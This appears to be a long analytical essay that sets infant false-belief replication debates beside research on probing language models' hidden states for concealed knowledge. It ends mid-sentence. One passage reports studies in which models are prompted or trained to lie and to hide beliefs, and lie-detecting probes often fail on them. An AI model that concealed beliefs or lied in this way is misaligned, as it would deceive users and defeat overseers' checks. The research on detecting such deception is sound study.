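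Neither age nor difficulty with anticipating seemed to explain the results, since the predicted pattern was no clearer in older toddlers or in those who had anticipated well in training. Eye movements were more informative. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the mouse and the bear, and did so more when the bear was watching. Toddlers mostly followed the mouse. They may have missed that the bear could see it, which would help explain their weak performance in the knowledge version, but not why they looked more towards the mouse when the bear was ignorant.

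The researchers offer several guesses about this result. The knowledge version may have bored toddlers because it was the fifth film in a row in which the bear watches the mouse hide. A slightly longer wait in the ignorance version may have weakened their memory of the first box and made the second stand out more. Or the toddlers may have understood the situation so well that they watched for the mouse instead of the bear, expecting the mouse to give the bear a signal and let the game continue.

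This last proposal is hard to accept on the present evidence. If looking less towards the mouse when the bear is ignorant counts as understanding, and looking more towards it also counts, the measure can't show a lack of understanding. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in their data directly supports the idea. They suggest testing it by making the two animals less cooperative. A toddler would then have no reason to expect a signal, and the extra looking should disappear.

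### Disagreement over what counts as a repeat

Researchers had argued over how much the failed replications meant before ManyBabies 2 reported its results. In 2018 Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate, who had each worked on one of the original experiments, published a commentary on the failed replications in *Cognitive Development*. They pointed out differences between the replications and the original studies, and suggested that the anticipatory-looking task might not reliably prompt children to make predictions.

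The first of these points had some merit at the time. A direct replication uses the original materials and procedure on a new sample. By Kampis and colleagues' count, only one earlier repeat of the two-window experiment had used the original films, the same number of them and roughly the same age group, without adding other tasks of the same kind. That repeat, by Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues, left the original training criterion out of its main analysis. The objection became much weaker in 2021, when a repeat that Southgate helped to run with the original films also failed.

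If the task doesn't make children predict, neither a failure nor a success with it is evidence about whether infants understand false beliefs.

Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and 13 co-authors replied to the commentary in the same year, in *Do infants understand false beliefs? We don't know yet*. They agreed with some of its methodological points but thought it underestimated how serious the failures were. They concluded that the question remained open, which is a much weaker claim than that infants lack the ability. One of the co-authors was Low, whose task was the only one that fully replicated with Kulke's adult participants.

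The philosopher Jane Suilin Lavelle has examined why such disputes are hard to settle. No experiment repeats another in every detail, so researchers have to judge which details matter, and their judgement depends on what they think produces the effect. Researchers who disagree about how infants understand others will therefore disagree about whether a second experiment repeated the first.

The studies in this dispute differ in such details. Kampis and colleagues replaced the sound of a ringing phone with a bell because they suspected that toddlers in 2019 might not recognise the ringtone. Kulke's adults had to click a mouse whenever an actress waved. Schuwerk's team used a longer chime. These differences should matter little if tracking beliefs is automatic, but any of them might matter if it depends on whether a child finds a scene interesting or learns when a door will open. Kampis and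 colleagues also wonder whether films that held toddlers' attention in 2006 still did so fourteen years later, since they lost 34% of their toddlers to inattention, against 6% in the original study. They add that the two studies applied the exclusion criteria differently, so the percentages may not be comparable.

Some flexibility of this kind is legitimate, because small changes can spoil an experiment. But Schuwerk and colleagues object that a theory should predict results beyond one exact set of materials. If its defenders can blame any failure on a detail they had not called important before, no result can count against it. The fair approach is to name such details before repeating the experiment, as the original researchers and those who ran later studies did when they designed ManyBabies 2 together.

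### When a null result is informative

A toddler who isn't trying to predict what the woman will do may look at either window, whatever the toddler understands about her beliefs, so Kampis and colleagues call their null result uninterpretable. In the second training film, the woman knows where the ball is, and a child can predict her reach without considering a false belief. Yet only 49 of 90 toddlers looked first at the correct side.

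Some arithmetic shows how badly this weakens the test. Suppose that a proportion *a* of the toddlers predict the reach and always look at the correct side, while the rest look at random. The proportion who look correctly is then

a + (1 − a) / 2.

Setting this equal to 49/90 gives *a* = 8/90. On these assumptions, 8 toddlers were predicting the reach, and the other 41 who passed the training film did so by luck. If all 8 understand false belief perfectly, they will all look in the right place in the test film, and so will about half of the other 41, for an expected total of 28 or 29 out of 49. A score must reach 32 to differ reliably from guessing, and this group would reach it only about one time in six. The experiment would probably have failed even if every child who was predicting the reach had understood the woman's belief.

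The original study has the same weakness. Of the 31 toddlers who reached the second training film, 20 looked at the correct window. If all 31 had been guessing, at least 20 would have looked there about one time in thirteen. Kampis and colleagues concede that some of those toddlers may have been exploring the scene or reacting to the lights. The training film was meant to select children who were predicting the woman's reach, but it may not have done so in either study.

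A training film can still be a useful positive control if it produces a clear effect in the group as a whole. Using it only to exclude individual children doesn't help much when most of those who pass do so by luck.

Adults serve as another control because they certainly understand false belief. If they don't look at the correct place, the fault probably lies with the film or the measure. In one condition of Wang and Leslie's study, the ball stayed in the scene at its new location, and neither adults nor children looked reliably at the place where the woman believed it was. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the adults probably predicted her action but their eye movements didn't show it.

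Both controls worked in ManyBabies 2. The toddlers anticipated the bear's exit in training, with about 61% correct first looks in the last film, and the adults' results showed that the test films could reveal sensitivity to what the bear knew. The toddlers' null result therefore carries more weight than the earlier null results, especially since the large sample made a small effect in the predicted direction much harder to miss.

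However, neither control shows that toddlers could follow the test films. The training films were simpler, since the bear never left and the mouse never changed boxes. Adults could follow the longer sequence, but that doesn't guarantee that an 18-month-old can. The closest thing to a control within the test was the knowledge version, in which the bear had seen everything and viewers only had to expect it to go to the mouse. Toddlers looked at the correct exit for 56% of the time in that version, slightly above chance. If they could barely follow the film in which the bear knew where the mouse was, their failure to treat an ignorant bear differently is only weak evidence that they don't understand ignorance.

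*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of ManyBabies projects. It reports that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that the methods have limits which larger samples alone cannot overcome. A large sample gives a precise estimate of where toddlers look, but that estimate can still be no evidence of what they understand.

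The ManyBabies 2 researchers designed the knowledge and ignorance films to match the false-belief films they planned to make later, so they were more complicated than necessary. The researchers now propose simpler films, in which the bear could stay in view throughout the knowledge version and fall asleep or wear a blindfold in the ignorance version. If toddlers then clearly anticipated the knowing bear's actions but expected the ignorant one to find the mouse just as easily, that would be real evidence that they don't take account of what the bear knows. Researchers on a follow-up project are also trying measures that don't require prediction, such as whether toddlers' pupils widen when a character acts inconsistently with what it knows.

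## The argument that language models know more than they say

Anyone who has a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the same experiment on it as often as they like, whereas an infant gets bored or looks away. Researchers can therefore check claims about a model's hidden knowledge far more thoroughly than claims about what infants understand, though they haven't necessarily done so.

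### Early probes for truth

A model trained to imitate people may learn their mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may learn to make mistakes that the raters don't notice. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a way to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states, without relying on the model's answers or on human labels.

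Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records a hidden state for each version. The "Yes" versions have something in common that has nothing to do with truth, so the researcher subtracts their average from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions. A probe then converts the two states into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

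(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25. The formula doesn't use the right answers. Burns and colleagues were betting that few features of a text other than its truth would fit this pattern.

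The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result. Accuracy therefore could not fall below 50%, and guessing on a typical test set of 400 questions would average about 52%.

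Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting questions with wrong answers before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. UnifiedQA appears to have still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But in a footnote, they report that the models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the extra text may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unusual.

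Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a probe on sentences labeled true or false. They reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is likely to add that this is an old misconception. They also argued that such a model would still produce falsehoods because it generates text one token at a time, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain.

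Their data consisted of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They trained the probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, the probe was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b. When they gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to label statements itself, its accuracy averaged 54%. But OPT is a small, early model, and its poor labels may reflect trouble with the task format as much as any gap between knowledge and answers.

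### Knowledge as correct ranking

A probe that sorts single statements into true and false may detect only that the model is unsure about some of them, and doubting an answer isn't the same as knowing the right one. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem with the definition introduced earlier, which compares different answers to the same question. For a question q and a score S, the share of pairs ranked correctly is

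K(q, S) = pairs in which S is higher for the correct answer ÷ all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, and then over a set of facts. Hidden knowledge then requires an internal score T for which

average K(T) > the highest average K(S) of any external score S + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences.

In a real example, the researchers asked the model Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three external scores and one internal score. The first external score is the probability that the model produces a given answer, and the second adjusts this for the answer's length. For the third, the researchers show the model the answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability that it replies "correct". The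 internal score comes from a probe.

| Answer | Correct? | Produces it | Adjusted for length | Judges it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
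| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. In the first column, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correct pairs, and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none. In the third, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. The probe gets all eight pairs right. If this were the whole dataset, the model would have hidden knowledge, with an internal K (1) 60% higher than the best external K (0.625).

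The example also shows how little a perfect K requires. The probe's output is supposed to be the probability that an answer is correct, but it is below 0.5 for all six answers, so judging each answer by its own score would mark them all wrong. "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group", at 0.080 compared with 0.065.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and another language model marked the answers. The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every type of question. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

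For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct. The researchers added the correct answer when the model had not produced it, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. In 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave the added answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so the model would almost never give most of these answers.

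This is the study's most striking result and the one that most needs a control, because the added answers came from a database and the wrong ones came from the model. In the probe's training data, the correct answers all matched the database, and the wrong ones came from a sampling method that makes odd outputs more likely. A probe that had partly learned to recognise standard names could therefore favour the added answer. But the correct answers in training were also the ones the model was most likely to give, so a probe that had learned to recognise likely answers would give a low rank to an answer the model never produced.

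Using the probe to choose among the models' answers improved accuracy only modestly. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the one of the 1,000 samples that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, or to 32.0% if the researchers first added the correct answer where it was missing. Without that addition, Gemma gained the least, one percentage point, although it had the largest gap in K. By this definition, a model can evidently have a great deal of hidden knowledge that is of little help in answering questions.

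The definition directly addresses only part of the inference from a mismatch to a hidden ability. It stipulates what counts as knowledge. It also requires a fair overt test, because the internal score must beat every external one, but Gekhman and colleagues could try only three external scores, and they trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions without training the external scores. An internal score may also use any of the hidden states from which the model computes its token probabilities, so it always has at least as much information as an external score. We should therefore expect some gap, and how large it is matters more than whether it exists.

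That leaves the first step, whether the signal is reproducible.

### Repeating an experiment on fixed weights

An exact rerun would show only that Gekhman and colleagues had reported their numbers correctly. Philosophy of science helps to explain which repeats would be more useful. In *What Is a Replication?*, Machery (2020) proposes that a replication takes a new sample of some part of an experiment, such as the participants, materials, setting or measurement, to find out how reliable the original was. Researchers treat a part as a "random factor" if it could have been different and they want to generalise beyond it. A result is reliable if it usually recurs when they sample these factors again.

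Halina (2021), in *Replications in Comparative Psychology*, applies this to studies of whether chimpanzees understand what others can see. The researchers draw conclusions about chimpanzees and seeing in general, not about one group of animals and one kind of barrier, so a later study with different animals, barriers and measures can count as a replication.

The claim that language models know more than they say is just as general. It covers questions, wordings and models that nobody has tested, so all of these are random factors. Gekhman and colleagues tested many questions but few models. Their definition requires every wording of a question, but they used only one because the experiment already took a lot of computation. For the same reason, they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the 40% gap can't be used to estimate the gap in larger ones.

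Training runs are harder to sample. Training Llama-3-8B again from different random starting numbers would produce different weights, and researchers can't tell from the released model whether the probe would work equally well on the retrained one. A study of one model with 1,700 questions is more like a study of one child who answers 1,700 questions than a study of 1,700 children. Its statistical tests can show that the result is not due to the particular questions chosen, but not that other models would give the same result. If researchers limit their conclusion to one model, its weights are a fixed factor and they don't need to sample other training runs.

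Machery thinks this account removes any need to distinguish direct from conceptual replications. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that it is too restrictive about what we can generalise from a replication. Halina's disagreement is more useful here. When a replication that changes many things at once fails, we can't tell whether the original result was unreliable or one of the changes spoiled the experiment. A close replication reduces that uncertainty, though it can also be difficult to carry out. Halina describes researchers who tried to repeat a chimpanzee experiment, with food on top of a tyre and inside it, and ran into problems they couldn't solve. The original team had met the same problems and solved them in a way their article did not mention.

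### Results on new statements and new models

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience when they repeated Azaria and Mitchell's study in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. Azaria and Mitchell did not state in their article which token's hidden state the probe used. Servedio and colleagues learned that it was the last token only by reading the code, which Azaria and Mitchell supply on request. The program that generated the false statements could not produce the same set twice because nobody had fixed its random seed, but the original statements were available. Using those, Servedio and colleagues reproduced the results almost perfectly. The best average accuracy was again 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2.

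Servedio and colleagues then changed the statements, because many of the original falsehoods were absurd. A program had inserted a property at random from elsewhere in the table, producing sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a probe might separate from true ones by how odd they are. The researchers used each model to select false statements that it rated about as plausible as the true ones, and kept only facts that the model seemed to know. On the same five topics, the accuracy of the original probes at their best layers fell from 83% to 74% for Llama 2 and from 72% to 65% for OPT. The probes evidently relied on more than implausibility, though it may have helped them.

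Results were much worse for sentences the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model a set of trivia questions, ten times each, and kept the questions it got right about half the time. New probes trained and tested on these answers averaged 55% to 60% accuracy, depending on the model and layer. Adjusting the cut-off did not help, and two other sets of questions gave similar results.

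This finding is compatible with that of Gekhman and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Servedio and colleagues asked whether one cut-off could separate right from wrong answers across many questions, and a probe can fail at that while still ranking the answers to each question well. They also used weaker models and chose questions that those models answered inconsistently. If a model gives five right and five wrong answers to the same question, it may be guessing, in which case a probe has no settled knowledge to find.

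Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found a simpler way to make such probes fail. They trained versions of Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and tested them on scientific facts, where accuracy was 81% to 83%. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy dropped to between 37% and 41%. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so these probes responded to it, but far too little. Like the three-year-olds who name the chocolate's real location, the probes were not guessing. They had picked up a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

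Adding the plain versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about companies, raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann expect more negated examples to produce a better probe. But they worry that researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they can establish, and that within that set truth will always coincide with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online.

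They also tried contrast-consistent search on the same kind of material, pairing each sentence with its negation. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers tested, they had learned to tell which sentences contained a negation, even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this. At one layer, their average output was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, which satisfies the formula almost perfectly.

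More consistency checks would not fully solve the problem. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals one, so "true and commonly believed" is just as consistent as "true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly observes that the method assumes knowledge will be the most prominent feature left after the subtraction, which is not guaranteed.

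This replication differed quite a bit from the original study, though. Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer texts with an answer attached, while the replication used short sentences with "not" in them. Their results also varied a lot between models, and the only model built like LLaMA had reached just 62%. The failure on LLaMA shows that the method doesn't work for statements in general, but the original 71.2% could still be correct.

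Studies from 2026 give mixed results. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored each new answer by how far its hidden state lay in the direction of that average difference. On multiple-choice science questions, choosing answers by this score gave Gemma-2-2B an accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. The score was much less impressive at telling whether a single answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.58 for the answer's probability. The paper is also listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its authors may have changed their minds, and I would not rely on it much.

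A harder test uses models that are known to hide something. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the reasoning the models write before answering. In the infant debate's terms, these models are a positive control. In an earlier test, prompts told 31 models of up to a trillion parameters to lie, and two probes of hidden states and a classifier that used token probabilities all did better on the more capable models. All three did much worse on the models with hidden beliefs. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached 82%, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic suggest that such failures may occur because detectors often learn from lies the model did not produce itself, and so pick up the wrong features.

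### Choosing the layer, the token and the questions

Infant researchers have to decide which children to exclude and when a look counts, and those decisions can change the result, as they did when Schuwerk and colleagues added back the toddlers who had failed the training film. Probing involves similar decisions, and the layer is the most obvious. These are Azaria and Mitchell's average accuracies:

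| Layer (of 32) | Llama 2-7b, prepared statements | OPT-6.7b, prepared statements | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 65% | 56% |
| 20 | 81% | 71% | 60% |
| 24 | 76% | 69% | 61% |
| 28 | 73% | 65% | 64% |
| 32 | 71% | 64% | 62% |

The 71% and 83% that Azaria and Mitchell emphasise come from the best layer for each model. The averages over all five layers are 67% and 77%. OPT's best layer also changes from the 20th to the 28th when the model has written the sentences itself, and they say they have no good guess as to why. Armstrong and colleagues found the best layer between 56% and 70% of the way through all five of their models. OPT's 20th layer fits that range, but its 28th and Llama 2's 16th do not.

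Choosing a layer is harmless if the researcher does it on separate data, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Otherwise, trying many options can produce false positives. With 32 layers and ten possible tokens, a researcher could train 320 probes, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% significance test even if the hidden states contained nothing relevant. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the most accurate of ten probes for each layer and topic. This does little harm to their main finding, that the probes fail, because the selection favours the probes.

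Other choices affect the results as much. Azaria and Mitchell's probe classified about 70% of the sentences OPT generated as true, so they used some of those sentences to find a better cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased the best accuracy from 64% to 71%. Armstrong and colleagues first tried subtracting the hidden state for a question with no answer, which scored 27.6% with Gemma-2-2B, close to guessing among four options. Subtracting the states for wrong answers at the same layer scored 66.5%. Labels can also be doubtful. Azaria and Mitchell's three judges marked as false a sentence saying that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day, which is true in winter.

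The closest parallel to excluding toddlers is the choice of questions. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model answers correctly, to make sure that it had the relevant knowledge. Servedio and colleagues kept questions that the model gets right half the time, reasoning that if it always answers correctly there are no errors to detect, and if it never does it may not know the answer. Both choices are reasonable, and they may explain much of the difference between the two results. Researchers could test this by running one probe on questions that a model always, sometimes and never gets right, and reporting all three results. Infant researchers can't easily make the same comparison when they have to exclude most of their toddlers after a training film.

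## Simpler causes that produce the same signal

In version A of Southgate and colleagues' film, a child who works out what the woman believes will look at the right-hand window, and so will a child who just follows the ball. Testing more children with the same film would not distinguish between these two causes.

To tell whether an infant's response reflects an understanding of false belief or a simpler cause, experimenters need a condition in which the two would produce different responses. Probes of language models need the same kind of test. If the true statements in a dataset are also the familiar ones, a probe that detects familiarity will appear to detect truth until someone tests it on unfamiliar true statements or familiar false ones.

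### Rules about behaviour

In *Infants' Insight into the Mind* (2005), Perner and Ruffman offered two explanations of Onishi and Baillargeon's results that do not involve belief. In the first, infants associate a person, an object and a place they have seen together, and look longer at a new combination. When the toy moved to the yellow box while the woman was away, the infants had seen her with the toy only at the green box, so her reach into the yellow box was a new combination.

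Later experiments tested this by keeping the person in view while she missed the crucial event, for instance because she had turned away. Falck, Brinck and Lindgren (2014), in *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, conclude that these experiments rule out a simple association based on her presence.

The second explanation is that children use the rule that people search for a thing where they last saw it. This is harder to test because, in a change-of-location task, a child using this rule always makes the same prediction as a child who attributes beliefs.

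Simple rules and an understanding of belief lead to different predictions in new situations, because an understanding of belief should work however the belief came about. The experiment with the two toy penguins tests this, since the woman never saw either penguin go under its cover. But a critic can always add another rule, such as "people expect a toy to look the way it usually does."

In 2011, Senju and colleagues tested whether infants were relying only on rules about visible behaviour. They let some 18-month-olds try on an opaque blindfold and others a trick blindfold that they could see through. The infants then watched a woman wear the blindfold while a puppet took an object away. Only those who had worn the opaque one looked where she would falsely expect the object to be. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so a rule about visible behaviour alone would predict the same looking in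 both. The infants had to apply their own experience of not seeing to someone else. The control is clever, but the study relied on anticipatory looking, the measure with the worst replication record.

Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues raised a related objection to the evidence from helping in *Helping as an Early Indicator of a Theory of Mind* (2018). They argued that the infants Buttelmann and colleagues tested may have used what they call teleology, which means working out what a person has good reason to do from the facts of the situation. When a man comes back to a toy he was playing with, he has good reason to get it, so the infant fetches it from wherever it is. But if he has just watched the toy go into one box and then tugs at the other, he is apparently after something else.

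A third box that has never held the toy would distinguish between the two accounts. If the man misses the move and then tugs at this box, an infant who attributes beliefs to him should conclude that he wants the box open, because he has no reason to think the toy is inside, whereas an infant who thinks only that he has good reason to get his toy should still fetch the toy.

### Novelty and distraction

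In *False belief in infancy* (2014), Heyes argued that most of the findings can be explained without assuming that infants see people acting on objects, which even a behaviour rule requires. She reviewed more than 20 experiments and proposed that infants look longer at colours, shapes and movements that differ from those they remember. What they remember depends on retroactive interference, in which a striking event, such as the person's return in many false-belief experiments, disrupts memory of what came just before it.

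Here is how she explains the four conditions of Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment:

| What happened before the test | Reach that infants looked at longer | Heyes's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow box slid out and back while the woman watched | Yellow | She had only ever reached towards green |
| The toy moved to yellow while she watched | Green | The toy's move had made movement towards yellow familiar |
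| The toy moved to yellow while she was away | Yellow | Her return disrupted the infants' memory of the move |
| The toy moved to yellow while she watched, then back while she was away | Green | The first move had made movement towards yellow familiar |

The explanation fits all four results, but only with extra assumptions. Before the test, every infant had seen the woman reach towards the green box three times. For green to be the more novel side in the second and fourth rows, one movement of the toy towards yellow has to outweigh those three reaches. In *How fresh a look?*, a reply to Heyes, Scott and Baillargeon say that her account therefore also assumes that infants' memory of repeated events fades rapidly. They say they know of no evidence for this, and they doubt that infants find a person's return after a short absence very disruptive.

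Heyes explains anticipatory looking in a similar way. In Southgate and colleagues' film, a ringing sound makes the woman turn her head. If the sound distracts children too, they may miss or forget what the puppet does next, falsely believe the ball is still where they last saw it, and expect her hand to appear there. In another experiment, tall screens meant to hide a piece of cheese from a cartoon caterpillar also partly hid it from the infants.

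She proposed testing all this with inanimate controls, which are films with the same movements and timing but no agent. If infants looked at these films in the same way, an understanding of minds could not be the cause of their looking behavior. As far as she knew in 2014, nobody had run such a control in infant false-belief research. Such a control would not be easy to design, since infants may treat a moving triangle as an agent.

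Scott and Baillargeon had already run a different kind of control. In their penguin experiment, infants looked longer when the woman reached for the transparent cover. Heyes argued that the woman's return had made infants forget which penguin was under that cover. In the control, the woman had no key to hide, so she held up an empty hand and otherwise made the same movements. Her return should have been just as distracting and the reach just as novel, but infants looked for about the same time whichever cover she reached for. Scott and Baillargeon explain that without a key she had no reason to prefer one penguin over the other.

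Heyes suggested that infants could not tell the penguins apart without the key. This is hard to reconcile with her own theory that infants attend to shapes and movements, because one penguin arrived whole and the other in two pieces. The control is the best evidence against her account, though it relies on infants showing no preference in a single experiment.

Scott and Baillargeon also point out, more broadly, that infants can see more than colours and shapes. When a woman repeatedly reaches for one toy instead of another, infants expect her to keep choosing it after the toys swap places. They typically don't expect this of a different person, or of the same woman if the second toy had been hidden from her before. But infants may not use this ability in every experiment, and adults too sometimes treat a person as just another object in the scene.

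Falck and colleagues suggest a more limited explanation, "interest contagion", in which infants find an event more interesting when someone else is watching it, and so remember it better. On this account, seven-month-olds in Kovács and colleagues' films who saw the ball leave after the character had gone would remember its departure less well, and so look longer when the screen dropped and the ball wasn't there. The account also predicts that this effect doesn't require the character to be present at the end, which is what Kovács and colleagues found. Falck and colleagues say that interest contagion can't explain Onishi and Baillargeon's results by itself.

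All these proposals raise the question of whether infants' looking times reflect anything beyond what is visually new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. In a typical study, infants watch one event until it is familiar. They then see an event that looks new but is unsurprising, such as a ball rolling along a new path, and one that should be surprising, such as a ball hanging in the air. For each study, the researchers calculated two differences:

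visual novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last familiar event

surprise effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event.

The visual novelty and surprise effects were about the same size, at 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations, or about 1.7 and 2.1 seconds of extra looking. But different factors changed the size of each effect, which suggests that surprise is not just more visual novelty. Infants who had watched the first event until they lost interest showed a larger visual novelty effect but not a larger surprise effect. The surprise effect was smaller in older infants, while the visual novelty effect did not reliably change with age.

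This is a good defence of looking time as a measure. Some tests suggested publication bias, but the surprise effect remained above zero after two corrections, at 0.17 and 0.23. It is only a partial defence of the false-belief findings, because the studies tested simpler expectations, such as that unsupported objects fall and that people take efficient routes. Infants who expect a woman to reach for the green box can be truly surprised when she doesn't, even if their expectation has nothing to do with her beliefs. The analysis also didn't test whether her return disrupts their memory.

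### The timing of a button press

Kovács and colleagues' adult experiment had a different problem. To make sure the adults were paying attention, the experimenters had them press a button when the character left the scene. The character had to leave earlier in films where the ball moved while the character was away. This changed the time between that button press and the next one, which was for the ball.

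*A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind* (Phillips et al., 2015) reports 13 experiments that examined this. Phillips and colleagues first replicated the original result with two independently made sets of films. Adults who did not expect the ball responded faster if the character did expect it. But adults who expected the ball themselves responded more slowly if the character also expected it, which Kovács and colleagues' theory doesn't predict.

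Next, the researchers changed conditions that should matter if the adults were tracking the character's belief. In some experiments the adults responded when the ball was absent, which should have reversed the pattern. In another, a permanent screen stood between the character and the ball, so the character could not form a belief about where the ball was. Neither change altered the results in the way belief tracking predicts. Finally, the researchers tested the two possible causes separately, and the effect appeared when only the timing of the first button press varied but not when only the character's belief varied.

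In *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues identified a weakness in how Phillips and colleagues had equalised the timing, which was either by dropping the first button press or by moving it to the character's return. Without a reason to watch the character leave, the adults may have stopped noticing what it had seen. El Kaddouri and colleagues kept the button press where it was, made every event happen at the same moment in every film, and still found the original effect among 57 adults. They also point out that one response normally delays the next for only a few hundred milliseconds, whereas the gap between responses here was always more than three seconds.

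So the timing can't be the whole explanation, but another simpler cause could still produce the result when the timing is equal. In the new films, the ball leaves the scene once if only the character expects it to be there, and twice if nobody does. Adults might be slower after two departures because they are more certain that the ball has gone.

This dispute also has little bearing on the infants, because they did not press buttons. The rival explanations of their looking are based on memory and interest.

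### The ball's last location

In the films with two windows, version A had replicated more often than version B, and viewers can pass version A just by following the ball. Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, therefore added a true-belief condition. It is like version A, except that the woman watches the puppet take the ball away. She has no reason to reach for either box, so viewers who track her belief should have no preference, while viewers who track the ball should still look at its last location.

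The researchers tested children aged four and a half to five and a half and adults with newly filmed versions, then more adults with an animation. Each group had 25 people per condition. The scores below run from 1, if viewers looked only at the ball's last location, to −1, if they looked only at the other side. I have reversed the sign for version B to make the scores comparable. An asterisk marks scores reliably different from zero.

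| | Version A | Version B | Woman sees the ball leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if viewers track belief | positive | negative | about zero |
| Expected if viewers track the ball | positive | positive | positive |
| Adults, filmed actress | 0.09 | −0.38* | 0.30* |
| Children, filmed actress | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.37* |
| Adults, animation | −0.13 | −0.18 | 0.05 |

Neither explanation fits all the results. If viewers were following the ball, that could explain the positive scores in the last column for the filmed versions, but the adults in version B should then have looked to the same side, and they looked to the other one. The actress had turned towards the side they looked at just before the measurement, which may have drawn their eyes there. The animation removed this cue, and none of its scores was reliable.

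The children in this study were old enough to pass the usual explicit test. Yet only 19 of the 75 looked at either window when the researchers recorded first looks. Kulke and colleagues conclude that the method may be unsuitable for measuring belief tracking and may not measure simpler kinds of prediction either.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a measuring instrument that learns, so some of what it reports may come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a 7 and "ran" always a 3. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by memorising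 which word has which label. They defined

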